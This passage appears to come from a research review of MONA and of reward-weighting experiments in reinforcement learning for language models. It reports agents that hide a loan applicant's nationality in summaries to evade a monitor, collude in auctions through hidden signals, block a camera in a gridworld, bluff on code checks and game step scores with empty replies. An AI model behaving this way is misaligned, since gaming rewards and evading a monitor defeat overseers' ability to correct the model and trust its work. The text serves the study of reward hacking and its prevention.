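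Lindner and his colleagues had expected to need this fuller approval and were surprised that MONA did well without it. He attributed this to the applications being short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and to the summaries having no length limit, so the agent could simply repeat everything. He would expect MONA to lose some performance in a task with long applications and short summaries. Such a task would be a better test of a small outcome weight, because the agent could learn something useful from outcome reward at the summary step, whereas in the published task it could learn almost nothing there except the exploit.

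The exploit was also easy to start. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it make the decisions instead. Early in ordinary RL, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, because even an untrained model responds to the tone of a summary. This suggests the exploit didn't yet depend on a private code. The agent developed a version that worked better for itself than for the copy only later in training. In the earlier model of training, a setup step increases reward only if the agent is likely to finish the exploit. The starting model was already fairly good at finishing this one, so that requirement was hardly an obstacle.

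MONA still trained the decision step on outcomes, so in principle the model could have learned to use any accidental trace of nationality in an honest summary. Lindner guessed that some statistical trace probably existed and that the model might have picked it up with stronger training.

### Training that misses what pays

In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent received a bonus for mentioning nationality instead of a penalty. This hardly changed the results. Ordinary RL still taught the agent to hide nationality in the summary and never to mention it openly.

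The mistake works as an unplanned ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, and it suggests that the step reward contributed almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before RL began. If the agent never mentions nationality, the monitor's score is always close to zero, so reversing its sign has almost no effect. We therefore can't infer from the mistake what would happen with a step reward that varied between the agent's attempts. But it does show that a model can hide what it is using even without a penalty for mentioning it openly.

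The reversed sign also shows how far from the optimum training can end up. An agent that openly discussed nationality could have earned up to 1 from the monitor and another 1 from a perfect decision, while hiding it earned at most about 1 in total. Open discussion was also the more obvious strategy, but training missed it because the model never tried it. For the same reason, a break-even weight calculated for this task may not predict which strategy the model learns.

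A fourth task, which Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, was set up to favor learning an exploit, but agents trained with outcome reward did not learn it. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a price limit for every auction, and its reward for winning was the gap between that limit and the price it paid. Farquhar and colleagues set the limits so that each agent had the higher one in half the auctions. The planted exploit was to collude by letting the agent with the higher limit win each auction for almost nothing.

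Ordinary RL credited each bid with rewards from the whole series, so agents could earn more reward by colluding. They told each other their limits, dropped hints and even hid signals in the size of their bids, and their rewards rose sharply when this worked. But they always drifted back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues say collusion didn't last because the training setup had to handle updates from several agents and much longer episodes. If agents can fail to learn a rewarding exploit under full outcome reward, then their failure to learn it under a small outcome weight is weak evidence that the weight is safe. An experimenter would first need to show that agents do learn the exploit under a large weight in the same setup.

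### Outcome information inside approval

A developer can set the outcome weight to zero and still reward outcomes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so nothing the agent itself did later could affect the credit for its summary.

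The exploit returned quickly. The agent could not coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would make the decision that nationality predicted.

Even slight leakage of the outcome gain into approval can be enough to favour the exploit. Under the earlier formula for foreseen outcomes, the break-even weight falls by an amount equal to the fraction of the exploit's gain included in approval. In the loan task, that weight started at about 0.003 at most, so approval that included 0.3% of the outcome gain would favour the exploit even without outcome reward. In the frozen-model test, approval included all of the gain that the frozen model could deliver.

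Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer decides on approval | Which outcomes can influence it |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only those the overseer could achieve |
| Predicts how useful the action is, without seeing what the agent does next | Those the overseer can foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees, perhaps including an exploit it doesn't mention |
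| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the result | Exploits that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly all, except those that depend on something the simulator lacks |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary RL | All of them |

The main coding and loan experiments used predictions of how useful an action is. The frozen-model test belongs with the cases where the overseer finishes the task. These are two points on the list, and Farquhar and colleagues leave the rest to future work. The hidden outcome weight rises roughly from the top of the table to the bottom, so a scheme with a stated weight of 0 can be more dangerous than one with a stated weight of 0.01 and better approval.

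### How far ahead the agent optimises

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld, a game in which an agent moves around a board of squares. The board is four by four. It has two boxes, and a hole in one corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent is supposed to push in one box, but it gets a reward of 1 for every box. The exploit is to push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward and an episode has at most 50 moves, so the total penalty is at most 0.5 and pushing in two boxes always earns more than pushing in one.

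Farquhar and colleagues first trained a policy that pushes in only one box. They then approved each move according to how much reward this honest policy would be expected to earn from the resulting position. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because the honest policy would not then push in a second box.

The researchers varied the agent's horizon, the number of moves over which it optimises its own reward, from 1 to 50. With perfect approval, the agent did the intended task at short horizons and cheated at long ones. Lindner described the change to Filan as a "phase transition", though it happened at different horizons for different starting positions. The agent cheated first from positions where the exploit takes fewer moves, then from more positions as the horizon grew, and eventually from all of them. The overall rate of cheating can therefore rise fairly gradually even if behaviour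 from each position switches at a definite horizon. The earlier calculation predicted the same pattern for outcome weights across different problems.

The paper is not entirely clear about how approval entered the calculation for horizons longer than one move. Its formula counts approval once, at the position where the agent's look-ahead ends. Its implementation notes describe adding approval to the reward and optimising over the whole horizon, which would count approval at every move. Over ten moves, that would make approval roughly ten times as important and reduce the effective outcome weight proportionately. It would also give the agent a reward of almost 1 for each move spent pacing beside the hole, so the agent would do better to delay finishing. The agents did finish at moderate horizons, which suggests that approval counted only once. The two descriptions would agree if approval measured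 the improvement in the position, for the same reason that such approval cancels out under reward mixing.

Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval. The agent was now incompetent at short horizons and needed a longer one to make up for the bad advice. Lindner said a fairly wide range of horizons, something like 5 to 15 moves, still gave good behaviour. The noise hardly changed the horizon at which cheating began, since that depends on how many moves the exploit takes. Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt, but he called random noise a fairly benign error. The experiment did not include a consistent bias in favour of setup steps, which would be more worrying.

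Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided the exploit better than an agent with very noisy approval. At short horizons, an agent trained only on outcome reward did not cheat, because the exploit's reward lay too far ahead. In this experiment, cutting off distant reward protected against the exploit, and very noisy approval partly undid that protection.

The small approval margin helps to explain this. A move in the wrong direction leaves the honest policy two moves further from the hole than a move in the right direction, but lowers approval by only 0.02. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, the highest level in that comparison, is 45 times larger and would often make a setup step look like the better move. If the second box takes ten extra moves, the exploit gains about 0.9. Under update mixing, the exploit would then be worthwhile above a weight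 of roughly 0.02, assuming that no setup step lowers approval more than a wrong turn does. As in the loan task, an overseer can give good guidance and still prefer honest work so slightly that a weight of 0.1 would override that preference.

### Harder exploits and unlearning

In another version of the game, Farquhar and colleagues used four boxes that only partly blocked the camera's view, so the agent needed one, two or three of them to hide the hole. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. Making the whole board bigger changed the results less, because the intended task then also took more moves.

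A small outcome weight might not give the same protection. By the earlier formulas, a longer exploit has a higher break-even weight under reward mixing, but under update mixing an exploit with three blocking boxes could have the same break-even weight as an exploit with one. Training might still take longer to find the longer exploit.

In most of the gridworld experiments, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy directly, without a neural network. They also trained neural networks with PPO, a common RL algorithm, and averaged the results over ten runs of each method. Ordinary RL learned to block the camera, and MONA learned the intended task.

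These runs didn't show whether MONA only kept the agent from discovering the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues therefore started MONA training from a policy that already cheated every time. The policy unlearned the exploit and learned the intended task in about as many training steps as an agent trained from scratch. They plotted the run with the highest observed reward of three, but all three looked similar. So MONA's rewards actively favoured honest behaviour, at least with perfect approval and no outcome credit beyond the current move.

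The same starting point would be well suited to measuring a break-even weight. An agent that already knows how to finish the exploit doesn't have to discover it, so luck in exploration would matter much less. An experimenter could give earlier moves a small share of the later outcome reward, repeat the training at several weights, and find the weight at which the agent stops unlearning the exploit. That weight might be lower than the one needed to teach the exploit to a fresh agent, but a cautious developer would want to know the lower number.

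### Heath's reproduction

Heath gives exact figures for the PPO comparison. At the end of training, ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of cases, did the intended task in 7.7% and failed in 0.7%. MONA with perfect approval never cheated and almost always did the intended task. Heath took these figures from result files that Google DeepMind had released, and he reran the version without neural networks. The figures therefore confirm the results of the original runs, but Heath did not independently repeat the full PPO training.

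The learned approval in his own experiments came from two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between them. This approval replaced the game's own reward, so the outcome weight was zero. Training the classifiers required examples of cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to recognise the exploit.

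None of Heath's settings brought the cheating back, including those with a horizon of four moves. But his best agent had hardly learned the game. It did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases, and its average return was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering until time runs out. If each training step was one move, its training amounted to about thirty full-length episodes. Most settings also had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and that his classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour.

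Heath presents his work as a start on testing the six kinds of approval, which he cites as Appendix B.3 (Section 6.3 in the updated paper). He reads the list as a conjecture that safety falls steadily as approval depends more on outcomes. His experiments don't yet test this, because he leaves approval based on simulated outcomes to future work. That kind of approval brought the exploit back in the loan task.

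## Experiments that change a reward weight and look for abrupt shifts

To find out whether an exploit appears gradually or suddenly as the outcome weight rises, an experimenter has to change the weight in steps and measure behaviour at each step. Researchers have done this in a few experiments with other reward weights, mostly on undesired behaviour that fits within a single answer.

### A fixed wrong weight and a more capable agent

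An early systematic study of when reward hacking appears came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents to control cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. Each task had a true reward, which they used only for evaluation, and at least one flawed reward for training. Four of the nine flawed rewards had the right components with the wrong weights:

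| Task | Wrong weight | Did true reward fall as the network grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | – |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Their main example involves a wrong measure rather than a wrong weight, because the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto a highway, but larger ones learned to stop the cars on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast and left the people on the ramp stuck.

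In all of these experiments, Pan and colleagues kept the flawed reward fixed and changed the agent. They varied the size of the network by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and, in some tasks, the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. Their results show that a weight can be safe for a weak agent and unsafe for a stronger one. That fits the break-even formula, since an agent that gets more out of an exploit has a larger outcome gain $g$ and a lower break-even weight. But the results don't show what the same agent would do as the weight changed. A small network may be unable to learn the exploit at all, in which case the jump would not be evidence about the effect of the weight.

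The wrongly weighted Riverraid reward in the last row looked safe when network size varied, but unsafe when training time varied. True reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

### Uneven weights in a diagram generator

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, changed the weights themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Three automatic scores from 0 to 1 measured whether a diagram followed the rules of the notation (syntax), how easy it was to read, and how closely it matched a reference diagram (meaning). The reward was a weighted average of the three, or −1 if the diagram was invalid. These are the scores for models that they had first fine-tuned on example diagrams:

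| Reward | Weights on syntax, readability and meaning | Llama's scores | Qwen's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{avg}}$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.869, 0.923, 0.592 | 0.876, 0.922, 0.584 |
| $R_1$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 |
| $R_2$ (0 for an invalid diagram) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.917, 0.931, 0.594 | 0.750, 0.964, 0.547 |
| $R_3$ | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 |
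| $R_4$ | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 |
| $R_5$ | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 |

With Llama, giving a score more weight than it had in $R_1$ lowered that score every time. With Qwen, extra weight on readability raised readability a little and lowered syntax, extra weight on syntax had no significant effect on syntax, and extra weight on meaning made meaning slightly worse.

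Llama's abrupt fall in syntax from 0.926 to 0.662 happened because training on $R_3$ got stuck, not because the optimum changed. Under $R_3$'s own weights, the collapsed model's scores are worth about 0.68 per valid diagram, while the scores of the model trained on $R_1$ would be worth 0.86. Rombach and colleagues suggest that when one score dominates and a model's attempts barely differ on it, comparing the attempts gives a noisy signal.

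It isn't clear that the uneven weights caused the collapse either. $R_{\text{avg}}$ and $R_1$ are mathematically identical, and Rombach and colleagues included both to check whether two separate implementations would give the same result. But when Llama was trained from the original model, without the fine-tuning on diagrams, syntax reached 0.839 with $R_{\text{avg}}$ and only 0.664 with $R_1$. The $R_1$ run used equal weights, yet all three of its scores are within about 0.005 of those from the $R_3$ collapse. There was apparently only one training run per setting, so nobody can tell how much of the collapse came from the weights and how much from chance.

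Qwen's result with $R_2$ is the closest example here of a model exploiting its reward. Without the penalty for invalid diagrams, the model used nearly the same simple structure for every description. Rombach and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, though they note that the structure does earn a high reward. Yet on the evaluation set, the model trained with $R_1$ would have earned slightly more under $R_2$ (about 0.76 compared with 0.75), so training may again have settled on a suboptimal policy. They tested only two penalties and one uneven ratio, which is too few to distinguish an abrupt shift from a gradual one.

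*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, a 2025 paper on a racing game, reports an even larger effect from a change of weights. A human expert adjusted the reward weights between rounds of training, and by the fourth adjustment the agent succeeded in 93.6% of races and never ran out of time. After the fifth, it succeeded in 26.0% and ran out of time in 52.0%. The expert supplied a whole new set of weights each time, so the result can't show which weight mattered or whether a smaller change would have hurt performance less.

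### Sweeping the reward for "I don't know"

Several studies vary a reward to control how often a model declines to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a model that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average by answering, so it should decline when $p$ is below 0.5. If declining earns $R_a$ instead of 0, the same calculation gives a cut-off of $(1+R_a)/2$.

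Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained models with five values of $R_a$:

| Reward for declining | Declining pays when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% (it never pays) |
| −0.9 | 5% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |

A model that followed these cut-offs would answer fewer and fewer questions as the reward for declining rose. Instead, the trained models answered far fewer questions at a reward of −0.9 than at −1, and the share they answered hardly changed at higher rewards.

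Normalisation could explain the jump. On a question that the model always gets wrong, declining earns 0.1 more reward than answering when $R_a=-0.9$ and 1 more when $R_a=0$, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two differences equal. The jump would then come as soon as declining has any advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested no values between −1 and −0.9, so the change could also be steep but continuous between those values.

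*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model drifts ever more slowly towards declining everything, rather than learning the correct cut-off for when to answer. It can escape this state, but only after an extremely long time, so an experiment that stops earlier would make the state look permanent.

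### A threshold predicted before training

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports the best threshold experiment so far. In one of its tasks, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns $r$ if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns $b$ with no check, so a bluff (calling a buggy function correct) always earns $b$.

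Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's claimed failures that the checker accepts. An honest attempt on a buggy function then earns $pr$ on average, and the bluff earns $b$, so training should favor honesty when $pr/b$ is above 1. Like the break-even weight, this condition compares the average rewards of two strategies. Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before RL, so they could predict the threshold without fitting it to the results.

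They also used logic puzzles with the same structure, and school maths problems on which a model could earn a guaranteed reward by saying "I don't know". They counted a run as honest if at least 60% of its final answers to problems where bluffing was possible were honest, and as collapsed if at most 20% were. For the maths problems, any attempt at an answer counted as honest.

| Starting model | $p$ | $pr/b$ where every run collapsed | $pr/b$ where every run stayed honest | Runs at each |
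|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 and 4 |
| The same, with extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1 and 1 |
| Three-level puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1 and 2 |
| The same, with extra training | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 | 0 and 3 |
| Code, Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| School maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |

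No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. On the two-level puzzles, the share of honest answers rose steeply with the ratio, from at most 3% at 0.80 to 68–85% at 0.95 and 94–98% at 1.07.

Just below the threshold, the result also depended on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs stayed honest and the other didn't, although they had looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bluffing earns more reward at first, so honest attempts become rarer, but the remaining ones get better because the checker rewards only valid ones. Honesty recovers if the success rate of these attempts rises enough before they disappear. Using a model of this process, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated the chance of recovery at 0% for a ratio of 0.80, between 15% and 59% for 0.93, and 100% for 0.95. So a single run can end at either extreme, while the average over many runs changes smoothly across a narrow band of ratios.

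To check this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with the checker, five stayed honest and two ended between honesty and collapse.

This resembles the earlier race between approval and practice at finishing an exploit, except that here the agent must improve at honest work before bluffing takes over. The experiment supports the idea that practice during training can move a threshold. It isn't direct evidence about multi-step exploits, because the bluff needs no setup step and no overseer gives approval.

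Early results could be misleading even above the threshold. Rewarding the model for answering "correct" on programs without bugs also made it give that answer more often on buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Raising the ratio to 3 caused the opposite problem, and both models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

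How wide the measured range looks also depends on the scale. For school maths, 0.78 to 0.94 looks narrow, but those values correspond to penalties for a wrong answer of about 9 and 3 respectively. The predicted threshold was a penalty of 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that dividing by it would lower the threshold for the two-level puzzles to $r=b$, a ratio of 0.77.

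### What a threshold test would need

None of these studies combines step approval with outcome reward or measures an exploit that needs a setup step. The coding task or Camera Dropbox would suit an experiment that does both, with the agent trained using update mixing.

The first grid of weights should span several orders of magnitude, because the break-even weight could be as low as the 0.003 estimated for the loan task. A second, finer grid should then cover the range where behaviour changes, because a smooth but steep curve, like the ones calculated for a small KL penalty, looks like a jump on a coarse grid. It would also help to measure the approval margin and outcome gain beforehand and publish a predicted threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov mention a study by Li and colleagues that similarly predicted whether audits would suppress reward hacking and was right in 33 of 39 runs.

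Experiments should include many runs at each weight near the threshold. If half the runs at a given weight learn the exploit, the chance that none do is one in four with two runs, but only about one in a thousand with ten.

Smaller weights also need longer runs, because they can delay an exploit without preventing it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) shows how a fixed stopping point could create a false threshold. Its models solved problems honestly for a while before they went back to cheating. Cheating returned steadily sooner as the limit on how many correct solutions could count in each update was lowered from 50 to 10. If cheating returned at steps 100, 200 and 300 under three settings, an experiment that stopped at step 250 would show a jump between the last two, even though the delay had changed smoothly. The experimenter should therefore record when cheating starts as well as how common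 it is at the end.

A policy's earlier training also affects how readily it learns to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the share of cheating examples in earlier fine-tuning affected both when cheating began during RL and how common it became. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) took a model that had learned to cheat and trained it on the true reward for 80 steps, which cut its cheating rate to 3%. When the exploitable reward returned, the rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model.

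At every weight, some runs should start from a policy that has never learned the exploit and others from one that already uses it. If neither group uses the exploit after long training, the weight is low enough for that task and overseer. If each group stays as it began, the weight is too low for the first group to learn the exploit but too high for the second to unlearn it.

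## Fixed-weight ablations in language-model training

Researchers who train language models on mathematics, code and tool use often add scores for individual steps to a reward for the correct final answer, and keep the relative weights of the two constant throughout training. They usually want higher accuracy, so they compare training with and without step scores and rarely try several weights. They also tend to face the opposite problem to the one in *MONA*, because their models exploit the step scores and the outcome reward limits this.

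The idea predates today's reasoning models. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process-based and outcome-based feedback on maths word problems. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding a step for progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. But in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui, Yuan and colleagues wrote that successful uses of step rewards in RL were still limited and that the leading models relied mainly on checkable outcomes.

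One of those models was DeepSeek's R1. According to *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's report on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, so R1 has no step-score weight to disclose. The technical report on Metis-1.6 gives its reward values, but they concern the length of correct answers, not the quality of steps.

### Adding up step scores

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. They scored steps with a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual solution steps as correct or incorrect. The reward model scores each step without access to what follows, which makes it closer to step approval than most learned scores. However, it scores correctness, while an overseer under MONA judges how much the step helps with the rest of the task.

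A nine-step answer from their training runs shows what goes wrong when ordinary RL adds these scores up. The first three steps discuss how to approach the problem and the other six try to solve it:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum (softened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
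| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The wrong steps get negative scores, which looks reasonable. But the sum gives the opening steps a large positive credit even though the answer fails, and gives every solving step a negative one, so the model learns to discuss problems without solving them.

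Cheng and colleagues call their alternative PURE. It credits a step with the lowest score from that step onwards, and gives nothing to steps after the worst one. To get this from an ordinary RL system, they multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score, so the new scores sum to the minimum. The last column of the table uses $T=1$, which softens the effect, while the training runs used $T=0.1$. Every step in the failed answer now loses credit, and the first wrong step loses the most.

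People who use process reward models to pick the best of several finished answers often judge each by its worst step. Summing the step scores during RL trains the model for something different, because good steps can make up for a bad one. *CAPER* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, has a similar mismatch. It describes ranking solutions by the product of their step probabilities, so that one bad step lowers the whole solution's score, but it sums the step scores during RL.

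In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, summed credit made training collapse at step 25, even when outcome reward was added. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With minimum credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, with or without outcome reward. One reason is that a sum can grow with the number of reasoning steps, while the outcome reward never exceeds 1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that summing accumulates the reward model's mistakes, so a few wrongly high scores can attract the model.

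Minimum credit has a disadvantage when the model can exploit the outcome reward. Take the earlier exploit with three setup steps, each lowering approval by 0.05, and an outcome gain of 0.5. If honest steps all score 0.80 and setup steps all score 0.75, the sum falls by 0.15 but the minimum falls by only 0.05, so the break-even outcome weight drops from 0.3 to 0.1. If honest work and the exploit both contain another step that scores 0.70, the minimum does not change, and the exploit increases total reward at any positive outcome weight. These numbers follow from the formula, and nobody has tested them in training. They suggest that a developer who switches to minimum credit because the step scores are unreliable may also weaken the overseer's protection against outcome exploits.

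### Outcome reward on a tenth of the problems

The mixed version of PURE adds the two rewards with equal weights. The advantage of response $i$ at token $t$ is

$$A_{i,t}=\big(r^v_i-\bar r^v\big)+\Big(\sum_{j\ge t}r^{*}_{i,j}-b\Big)$$

where $r^v$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar r^v$ is its average over the other responses to the same problem, and $b$ is the average step return of those responses. The formula does not divide by a standard deviation, so normalisation cannot cancel the weights.

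However, Cheng and colleagues gave the mixed version correct answers for only a tenth of the problems, chosen at random. The model could not tell from a problem whether it was one of these. If the updates are small, the average effect is therefore close to that of an outcome weight of 0.1 on every problem, for the same reason that alternating between two rewards approximates a mixture of them.

With step scores alone, PURE trained well until training step 270, when the step scores rose sharply and the share of correct answers fell. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The process reward model rated these replies highly because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect the missing solution. The same failure occurred in every experiment that used only step scores. Adding the small amount of outcome reward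 kept training stable, even at twice the learning rate.

If the model would otherwise answer 60% of problems correctly, replying "Thank you." at an outcome weight of 0.1 gives up an average of 0.06 in weighted outcome reward per problem. The reply is worthwhile only if it earns at least that much more from the step scores. In these runs, a weight of about 0.1 was enough to steer the model away from an exploit. The same weight could steer a model towards an exploit that earned more outcome reward than honest work.

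The "Thank you." exploit takes a single step, and so does a third exploit that Cheng and colleagues found. With a different baseline, which subtracted an average score for every step, answers with more steps lost more reward. The model eventually wrote its whole answer as one very long step, which left the process reward model with almost nothing to check separately. Thinking without solving also needs no setup, because each thinking step earns a high score by itself.

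Cheng and colleagues also changed the relative weights once, by doubling the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B. This halved the average outcome weight to about 0.05. Training seemed normal for 360 steps. At step 361, the answer checker began to accept some long, repetitive responses as correct, and by step 365 both rewards and accuracy had collapsed. They blame the collapse on the wrongly accepted responses. They tried detecting repetitive responses and scoring them zero, but this helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

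The collapse was abrupt, coming only five updates after the first warning. But the weight was fixed during the run, so the abruptness does not show that there is a threshold between 0.05 and 0.1. A single run at the doubled weight also does not show that doubling caused the collapse. The run is still evidence that an outcome check can reward the wrong thing in mathematics, where researchers usually trust such checks most.

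### Accuracy with and without step scores

Two other methods combine learned step scores with outcome reward at a constant weight. Cui and colleagues developed PRIME, which trains its process reward model on the agent's own answers during RL. PRIME subtracts the average for other answers from both the later token scores and the outcome reward, then adds the two without a separate weight. The scoring formula includes a coefficient of 0.05, but this does not necessarily act as a weight, as explained below.

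In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learn step scores by comparing the agent's answers with expert solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They give the outcome reward a weight of 1 and the step scores a weight of 0.05 for one model and 0.1 for another, so the outcome weight is 20 times the step weight for the first model and 10 times for the second.

| Study and model | Outcome weight | Outcome only | Step scores only | Both |
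|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | About 0.1 on average | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 0.1 on average | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | About 0.1 on average | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 36.9 | – | 41.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 20 | 31.7 | – | 33.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 10 | 38.4 | – | 41.6 |

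The figures are average percentages on each study's own benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The row from Cui and colleagues shows results after 240 training steps. In the row from Cheng and colleagues, the outcome-only runs had answers to all the problems, while the mixed runs had answers to a tenth of them.

Combining both rewards beat outcome reward alone in every row, but some of the gains depend on very few problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version trained with both rewards scored 82.5% on AMC23, a benchmark of 40 competition problems, while the versions trained with either reward alone scored 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The paper reports an average of 49.3 for step scores alone on this model, but the five results in that row average 48.3, the same as for outcome reward alone.

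The result for the smaller model in *rePIRL* is similarly fragile. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 2.8 points in mathematics, but their table gives 1.8. About three quarters of the 1.8 points comes from AIME 2024, where the mixed version solved three of the 30 problems and the outcome-only version solved one. When they sampled 16 answers per problem instead of taking the most likely answer, the gain fell to 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one.

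Benchmark results can also hide an exploit. Cheng and colleagues report results for each model's best checkpoint, so the 45.6% and 48.3% for step scores alone probably come from before the models learned to write "Thank you." A developer who looked only at the table would think that rewarding step scores worked about as well as rewarding correct answers.

Step scores don't reliably help. Wu and colleagues also trained their smaller model with PRIME and two other methods for learning step scores, and all three did worse than outcome reward alone. With the larger model, only PRIME did better. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues likewise say step scores are often better for choosing between finished answers, but outcome rewards can beat them in RL.

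The quality of the scoring model matters too. When Wu and colleagues reduced the step-scoring model from 3 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy fell from 33.5% to 31.8%, almost the same as with outcome reward alone. They used one weight for each policy model, so their results don't show whether a different weight would have worked better with the smaller scorer.

The strongest case for step scores is on problems where outcome reward provides almost no training signal. Wu and colleagues trained only on problems that Qwen3-4B could not solve. Outcome reward produced little improvement for a long time because almost every answer got zero, while step scores helped early on.

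### Step scores that already contain the outcome

Learned step scores can include outcome reward even when the outcome weight is zero, just as approval in the loan task could include the result of the decision. Liu and colleagues distinguish scores that estimate a step's contribution to the final answer from scores that judge whether the step itself is correct, and only the second kind can be independent of the outcome.

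Yang and colleagues report that researchers have moved away from paying people to mark steps. One common replacement is to continue a partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This is cheap, but it measures outcomes. Zhang and colleagues, whose work *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also describes, found that such labels are often worse than human ones and proposed keeping labels on which both methods agree. The survey also lists a more direct method, FreePRM, which labels steps according to whether the solution's final answer was correct.

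| Step score | What the scoring model learns from |
|---|---|
| PURE | Human judgments of individual steps |
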